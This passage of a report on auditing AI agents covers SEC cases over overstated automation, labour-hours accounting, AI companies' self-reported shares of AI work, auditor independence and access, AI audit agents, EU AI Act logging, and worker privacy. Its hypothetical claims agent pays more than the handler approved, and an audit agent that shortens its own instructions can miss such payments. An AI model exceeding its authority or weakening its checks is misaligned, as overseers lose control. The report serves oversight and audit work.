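Presto reported "non-intervention" rates of over 95%. These rates covered only interventions by the restaurant's staff, so an order entered entirely by a worker abroad still counted as free of intervention. One executive warned colleagues in January 2023 that Presto was quoting this figure to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". Other rates came from the company whose technology ran the system at Presto's largest customer, and Presto had not verified them independently.

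Presto settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court has tested them. It had already corrected the figures itself in late 2023, after learning of the investigation. It disclosed then how much its system relied on people, and that the non-intervention rate on its own technology averaged 85%, even under the narrow definition.

The other case, still unresolved, concerns Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any website. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, told an investor in February 2020 that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, when contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand. It also alleges that an employee told Saniger in June 2021 that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The SEC's public notice of the case, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert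 Saniger* (2025), lists the penalties the agency seeks, including fines and a ban on running public companies.

Saniger also faces criminal charges. The Justice Department alleges that he restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret. He has pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes both cases as at an early stage and gives 5 November 2026 as the date of the next conference in the criminal case.

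If the allegations are true, the Nate case also shows how direct observation can fail. An employee of one investor placed a test order, and it went through. The SEC alleges that engineers stood by during demonstrations to complete such orders, and that Saniger gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that staff would process any later orders promptly. An auditor should therefore place test orders without warning, from accounts the company can't recognise, although a completed order still won't show whether a person or software completed it.

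Spending would have been better evidence. The Justice Department alleges that Nate used hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines. A company whose software completes 95% of its orders has little reason to pay hundreds of people to process purchases, so the auditor could have checked the claimed rate against the call centre's invoices. The claims office can make the same check on its suppliers if their contracts require them to report the hours their staff spend on the office's work.

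### Counting all the human hours

Even an accurate share of claims doesn't show how much work people still do. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, sets out a labour account that does. Canale developed it for the reviews that large companies carry out before they buy or build software, but it applies to any process with a steady flow of cases:

human hours = cases × [*q* × exception hours + (1 − *q*) × review hours + rework hours] + upkeep

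Here *q* is the fraction of cases that people handle themselves. Exception hours are the time they spend on each of those cases. Review hours are the time they spend checking each of the other cases, and rework hours are the time they spend on corrections, averaged over all cases. Upkeep is work that doesn't belong to any single case, such as maintaining the agent and updating its rules. The office's figures for September are:

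| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | Claims system |
| *q* | 0.32 | Event log: people settled 320 claims |
| Exception hours | 1.5 | Time records for those 320 claims |
| Review hours | 0.05 | Handlers checked 170 of the agent's 680 claims, at 12 minutes each |
| Rework hours | 0.04 | Handlers corrected the 50 reopened claims, at 48 minutes each |
| Upkeep | 120 hours | Time records of engineers and managers |

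The total is 1,000 × (0.32 × 1.5 + 0.68 × 0.05 + 0.04) + 120 = 674 hours.

Before the office had an agent, people spent 760 hours on the same mix of claims and 40 hours on upkeep, 800 in total. They now work 16% fewer hours, although the agent settles 68% of the claims.

The two percentages differ so much mainly because the agent took the quick claims. Suppose the 320 claims that people still handle always took 1.5 hours each. They would have accounted for 480 of the original 760 hours, or 63%. The other 680 claims would have taken 280 hours, about 25 minutes each. The agent saved those 280 hours, but checking its work takes 34 hours, correcting it takes 40, and upkeep has risen by 80, so the net saving is 126 hours.

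Canale gives a general formula for this effect:

φ = *q* + Cov(*T*, *e*(*T*)) / *h*₀

In this formula, φ is the fraction of the original hours that belonged to the cases people keep, *T* is the time a case originally took, *e*(*T*) is the chance that a case of that length goes to a person, and *h*₀ is the average time per case. The covariance is positive if longer cases are more likely to go to people. At the office, it adds 0.31 to *q*, so the 32% of claims that people keep account for 63% of the original hours.

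The saving could also disappear. If the agent passes on difficult claims with a muddled draft that the handler has to correct, each might take 1.9 hours instead of 1.5. The total would then be 802 hours, slightly more than before the agent was introduced, even though the agent would still be settling 68% of the claims.

A fall in business could have the same effect, because much of the upkeep is fixed. With 300 claims a month and the other figures unchanged, the office would need 286 hours with the agent and 268 without it. Canale gives a similar example with two kinds of review on one platform. Human work on the common kind, with 95 reviews a month, falls from 2,280 hours to 820, while work on the rare kind, with five reviews a month, rises from 120 hours to 174. The total falls by 59%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would miss the increase for rare reviews.

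The account should include suppliers' staff, because moving work to another company doesn't remove it. Suppose the office also pays for an "automated" service that reads invoices, and the supplier's employees spend 60 hours a month correcting its output. The true total is then 734 hours, and the saving is 8% instead of 16%.

The framework has a single author, Canale, and all of its labour figures are synthetic. Canale tested three language models on reviews of 300 invented projects, but measured the quality of the reviews, not anyone's hours. In one set of calculations, Canale kept the same division of cases between people and agents and varied only the other terms. An operation that began with the equivalent of 140 full-time staff then needed between 44 and 169. These calculations can't predict what will happen in a real office, but they show that the change in human hours can't be worked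 out from the share of cases alone.

The formula gives the right total as long as every hour appears in it exactly once. Errors are more likely to come from poor inputs. The office has to record its baseline before the agent arrives, because afterwards it would depend on people's memories. If the mix of claims changes later, the office also has to adjust the baseline, or it may credit the agent with savings that came from a month of easy claims. Canale reports the initial installation separately from the monthly account, so an office that wants to know when the agent will break even must add it back.

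The account doesn't measure quality either. If the agent underpays a claimant and nobody notices, the error adds no hours of rework and the office looks more efficient than it is.

### The shares that AI companies publish

AI companies have begun to publish the share of their own work that AI does. Each company below measured its own figure:

| Published figure | Unit | Denominator | What an outside auditor would need |
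|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude "leads" 26% of the work (August 2026) | Work at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 | The company's AI research and development | A random sample of the work, for people to rate independently |
| Anthropic: Claude writes over 80% of the code (May 2026) | Code | Code merged into the company's shared codebase | The code's history, and the rule for crediting code that both Claude and a person worked on |
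| Google: AI generates over a quarter of new code (October 2024) | Code | New code at the company | The same, and the rule for counting suggestions that complete a line |
| OpenAI: people intervened in over half of tasks (September 2026) | Agent tasks | Successful tasks in the range of 4 to 8 hours | The definition of an intervention, and the records of failed tasks |

Anthropic used its own Claude models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure. Rating errors matter because at least 64% of the work was at level 3, one level below the work counted in that figure. If the models had wrongly raised one in ten pieces of level 3 work to level 4, about 7 of the 26 points would be error. It is just as possible that they rated some level 4 work too low. People could measure these errors by rating a few hundred randomly chosen pieces of work without seeing the models' ratings.

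The share of code written by AI comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. The Next Web puts the share at 80% in its headline, while The Decoder puts it at over 90%. An auditor would have to find out whether the two percentages cover the same code and period. The Decoder also reports that Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect measure that overstates the gains. A model can write a long program where a person would write a short one, which raises the model's share without adding anything useful.

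People can still do a lot of the work when AI writes a high share of the code. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces code faster than staff can check it. Measuring AI's share of merged code leaves out those hours of review, which a measure of labour would include.

The measured share changes again if the unit is a decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The balance depended on the user, because Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew the field well.

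Google's figure is two years old and reveals little about the company today. When chief executive Sundar Pichai announced it, he said that engineers reviewed and accepted the code that AI had generated. Measuring AI's share of new code counts all such code as AI's work, however much the engineer contributed. An engineer who accepts a suggestion for the end of a line has done most of the thinking, whereas one who accepts a finished program may have done very little.

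OpenAI's figure is unusual because it counts human involvement instead of AI output. But it covers only successful tasks, and people may have had to finish or redo the failed ones. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and succeed at 60, with people intervening in 33 of the 60. The agents completed 27 tasks unaided, which is 45% of the successes but only 27% of the attempts. An intervention could also be anything from a one-word reply to an afternoon of debugging, so an auditor would need to know the hours people spent to measure how much work they did.

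## Who should do the checking, and what records can they demand?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each measured their own share of AI work. The claims office has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the people who know its records best are the ones who run the agent. It has four possible auditors:

| Auditor | Access | Independence | What its conclusion is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating team | Everything, every day | None, since it would check its own work | It can catch faults early, but a clean result proves little to anyone else |
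| Internal audit | Nearly everything, if the board insists | Separate from the team, but on the same payroll | Good evidence for the board, weaker for outsiders |
| Outside firm | Whatever the contract provides | A separate business, though the office pays its fee | A formal opinion that outsiders can use, within a stated scope |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Separate from the office and its budget | An official finding on whether the office obeyed the law |

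The operating team should still compare the agent's log with the gateway's list every day, because nobody else is likely to catch a faulty update the same day. But the team also decides what counts as an error. An engineer who finds 40 payments that don't match might add a rule to ignore them, for what seems like a good reason, and the next month's result will show no errors even if similar mismatches continue.

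A regulator can compel the office to hand over records, but it checks whether the office complied with the law, not whether it kept to its own limits. An agent that pays a garage £2,900 when the handler approved £2,400 has broken the delegation schedule but may not have broken any law.

### Staffing an internal audit

Internal auditors check how an organisation runs and report to its board rather than to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for AI developers to staff this work.

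Employees who audit their own company know its systems and can read sensitive records without taking them off-site. But outsiders may feel that the company is judging its own work, and an auditor who used to work on the agent might end up testing a control they designed. A cooling-off period reduces that risk. An external provider looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how people actually work, and the company must send it sensitive data. It also has a conflict of interest if it sells the company advice or software.

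Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal head of audit plans the work and brings in specialists for parts of it. Companies can also change their arrangement over time. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024. The comparison relies on argument and examples from other industries, and doesn't measure how many faults each arrangement finds.

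A mixture would probably suit the claims office too. Its internal auditor could hire an engineer who didn't build the gateway to spend a week testing it. The office would need a separate outside firm only if others, such as the insurers whose claims it handles, wanted to rely on the result.

### How access limits the conclusion

IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) allows two levels of confidence in an assurance conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the office's statement about its payments is fairly stated". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest the statement is wrong. Readers could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

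Internal auditors face a similar choice. According to Gomez and colleagues, the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) expect them to have unrestricted access to the data, records, property and people they need. If an auditor's access falls below a certain minimum, the auditor can offer only limited assurance. Gomez and colleagues sort the information into four types, which the claims office would also have:

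| Type | At the claims office | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Delegation schedule, designed mix, reporting lines | What management intended |
| Procedural | Settings of the approval step, handlers' instructions | Whether the controls would work if people used them |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, records of past errors | How people work on a busy day |
| Technical | Grants, the gateway's list, the agent's log | What the agent did |

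An auditor who sees only the first two types can judge how a control is designed but not whether it works in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident procedures in 2017 but was attacked through known security holes it had left unpatched. At the claims office, the delegation schedule and the approval settings could both be correct in a month when somebody switched off the approval step for an afternoon.

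An auditor with restricted access can still reach a narrower conclusion. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether people could retrain one of its models for dangerous purposes. METR worked from documents, without access to the model's internal parameters, and made recommendations about the method. This review was useful for assessing the test's design, but it could not have confirmed the test's results.

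### What an outside firm must settle first

ISAE 3000 lists five characteristics of the suitable criteria that a firm needs before it accepts the work, and a badly written designed mix can fail on any of them:

- **Relevance.** A share of "heads" says little about who decides the claims.
- **Completeness.** A count of human hours that leaves out a supplier's staff omits part of the work.
- **Reliability.** Two auditors should reach much the same answer, which is unlikely if they have to judge whether a claim was "mostly" human work.
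- **Neutrality.** A rule that counts a claim as human work whenever a handler opened the file favours an office that wants to report more human control.
- **Understandability.** Readers will take "AI-assisted" to mean different things unless the office defines it.

If the firm believes a restriction imposed by the office would prevent it from reaching a conclusion, it must decline the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it to go ahead. The office also can't avoid an awkward finding by changing the terms later. Suppose the firm finds the 19 unapproved payments in its first week, and the office then asks it to look only at small claims. The firm may agree only if there is a reasonable justification for the change, and it must not disregard the evidence it already has.

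A favourable opinion also means something different from the verdict "supported". An assurance opinion states whether the information is free from *material* misstatement, roughly, errors that could affect readers' decisions. The £500 overpayment to the garage contradicts a claim that the agent kept to the approved amount on every payment. But a firm giving an opinion on the office's total payments for the month might reasonably consider £500 too small to matter. Zhao and colleagues leave materiality out of their method, so a reader needs to know which kind of conclusion the auditor has given.

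Most accountants will need an engineer's help with an agent's records. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to check the competence and objectivity of any such expert and agree on the scope of their work. IAASB (2026) has amended these rules for external experts, and the changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### How often to check

An audit describes a past period, but an agent can change overnight. Gomez and colleagues report that the IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends reviewing it every quarter, but sets no fixed interval for auditing a particular activity. Organisations usually audit high-risk activities every year.

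That is too slow for a claims agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model in March. The office could have software test every payment daily, check the mix monthly, and order an extra, focused review after any change of model or serious incident. Gomez and colleagues describe such reviews as taking about six to eight weeks. More frequent full audits would repeatedly take handlers away from claims for interviews and document requests, and the lost hours would show up in the labour account.

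Organisations that use automatic testing still need an auditor, because somebody has to check the testing software. If the software compares payments with approvals by payee but not by amount, it will pass the £2,900 every day.

### AI agents as auditors

Agents already do some audit work. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* describes a practitioner whose organisation uses one agent to request information from managers and check their replies. If something is missing, the agent asks again, so the auditors don't have to chase people for documents.

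An agent can also read far more records than a person. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from the FRC, which regulates British auditors, gives a hypothetical example in which a language model reads all of a company's sales contracts for signs that the company may have recorded revenue wrongly. Ordinary software turns those signs into a score for each contract, and people test the contracts that score above a threshold. The FRC warns that a procedure like this can cover every item but give weaker evidence about each one than traditional testing would.

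In September, an audit agent could read all 20,000 of the claims agent's actions and send 300 to a person. But a clean result for the other 19,700 would be only as reliable as the audit agent is at catching violations. The office could measure the audit agent's catch rate by planting violations, as it does for its handlers. The FRC similarly expects firms to test their tools on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases, and suggests they may want to test again after an update.

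The FRC also describes how an agent working through many steps may repeatedly shorten its instructions to save space, until their meaning changes. In a long audit, an instruction to "check that a person approved the payee and amount" might shrink to "check that a person approved the payment", and the garage's £2,900 would then pass.

An audit agent needs the same evidence as a human auditor, however capable it is, because it can't find a payment that is missing from the only log it can read. Its findings must also be traceable. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool that summarises board minutes must cite a numbered passage for everything it includes, and the auditor still reads the minutes. An audit agent that reports an unapproved payment should likewise give the gateway's entry number and the part of the approval log it searched, so that a person can repeat the check.

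The office also has to decide who controls the audit agent. If the team that runs the claims agent can edit the audit agent's instructions, the audit is no more independent than the team's own checks. If both agents use the same model, they may also miss the same errors. The FRC notes that a different model can catch errors the first one misses. The audit agent should have permission to read records but not to change them or make payments. Since it may read every medical report in the office, somebody should audit its authority too.

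AI developers face this problem on a much larger scale. In a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. They warn that people may struggle to understand and verify this oversight.

Professional guidance is developing quickly, but much of it concerns AI in general or the auditor's own tools. The FRC wrote its guidance for firms that use AI in financial audits, not for auditors who examine a client's agents. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, added material on auditing AI to the fifth edition of its audit framework in 2026. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* include a questionnaire that helps a board's audit committee judge whether the internal audit plan covers AI adequately.

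### The records that European law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. After an amendment in 2026, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Four articles of the Act matter most to an auditor:

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
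|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the company that supplies the system) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, and override or stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

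As Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records settle a given claim. It requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. For other systems, it doesn't explicitly require the payee, the amount, or a second record kept outside the control of the team that runs the agent. A company could therefore meet its duty under Article 12 and still be unable to show that its agent stayed within its authority.

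Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. An auditor who arrives in January to check the previous year could find that the office has lawfully deleted the logs from before July, unless another law required it to keep them longer. The office should keep logs for its full audit cycle, plus extra time to investigate what the audit finds.

Many agents fall outside these duties. The insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that settles car and household claims would probably not be high-risk. But Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If the office used AI to rate its handlers as part of a mix audit, the auditing tool could be high-risk even if the claims agent isn't.

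If the authorities make a reasoned request, providers of high-risk systems must also give them access to any logs the providers control. A customer or business partner who doubts the office's claims can't use this rule to demand logs. Anyone other than the authorities will usually need a contract, agreed before the dispute, that gives them the right to inspect the records.

Rules for the companies that develop the largest models deal with different questions. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to assigning responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risks (large-scale dangers from their models) and to reporting the results to the board. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code lets companies choose who does the checking. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. A register might help the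 claims office choose an auditor, but it wouldn't determine what the agent was allowed to do or how much work people should keep.

### What companies must disclose about their workforce

Laws on layoffs provide a little information about how work is divided. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers on its mass layoff notice form whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the job losses. The notice requirement generally applies to businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state, so an office with nine handlers wouldn't file one.

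Even a large insurer could move most of its claims to AI agents without having to answer the question, by retraining its handlers or leaving posts empty as people retire. An employer that does lay people off gives its own account of the reason, and several causes may overlap. A "yes" suggests that automation played a part, but doesn't show what share of the work AI agents do now.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in November 2025, would collect more. It would require large companies to report every quarter on AI-related layoffs, hiring, unfilled posts and retraining. These reports would capture the insurer that stops replacing people who leave. But they would count jobs, and at the claims office the agent's share of claims rose from the designed 54% to 68% in September without any change in jobs. Neither rule would have revealed that the agent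 was taking extra claims or that the handlers were losing practice.

### The privacy of the people being counted

A mix audit needs records of human work, which are often personal data. The GDPR requires an employer to have a specific purpose for collecting such data, to collect only what it needs for that purpose, and to keep the data no longer than necessary. Staff consent is rarely a sound basis for collecting the data, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

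The office can reduce the data by starting from each audit question:

| Question | Least data that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What share of claims did the agent settle? | "Person" or "agent" for each claim, without names |
| Did every handler get enough practice? | A monthly count for each handler, under a code |
| Did an authorised person approve this payment? | The person's name, the payee, the amount and the time |
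| How many human hours did the process take? | Total hours for the team |

Auditors need to see a name beside an individual claim only for the question about approval, and they don't need screen recordings for any of these questions. The office may have to keep the named record for as long as someone could dispute the payment, but it could delete the practice counts soon after the audit.

In a small office, totals can reveal one person's figures. Suppose the office reports that its nine handlers settled 42 practice claims, and that the eight who work full-time settled 39. Anyone who knows the part-time handler can work out that he settled three. The office should therefore avoid publishing totals for groups that differ by only one or two people.

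Auditors sometimes need the detail anyway, for example to check whether one handler approved fifty claims in a minute. Gomez and colleagues suggest safeguards for sensitive technical records that would also work here. The office could give names only to the auditor who needs them, for a limited time, on a system that blocks copying and logs what the auditor opens.

Employees may also have a collective say. In Germany, a works council elected by staff has a right of co-determination over technical systems designed to monitor employees' conduct or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. An event log that the office installs to check its agent could qualify, because it also shows when each handler worked and how quickly. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using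 a high-risk system in the workplace.

An agreement with the staff could let auditors use the approval times but forbid managers to use them in appraisals. This would help the audit as well as the handlers. If handlers expect a manager to judge them by how long they keep a file open, they can leave it open without reading it, and the auditor can no longer use the times to tell who read the invoice.
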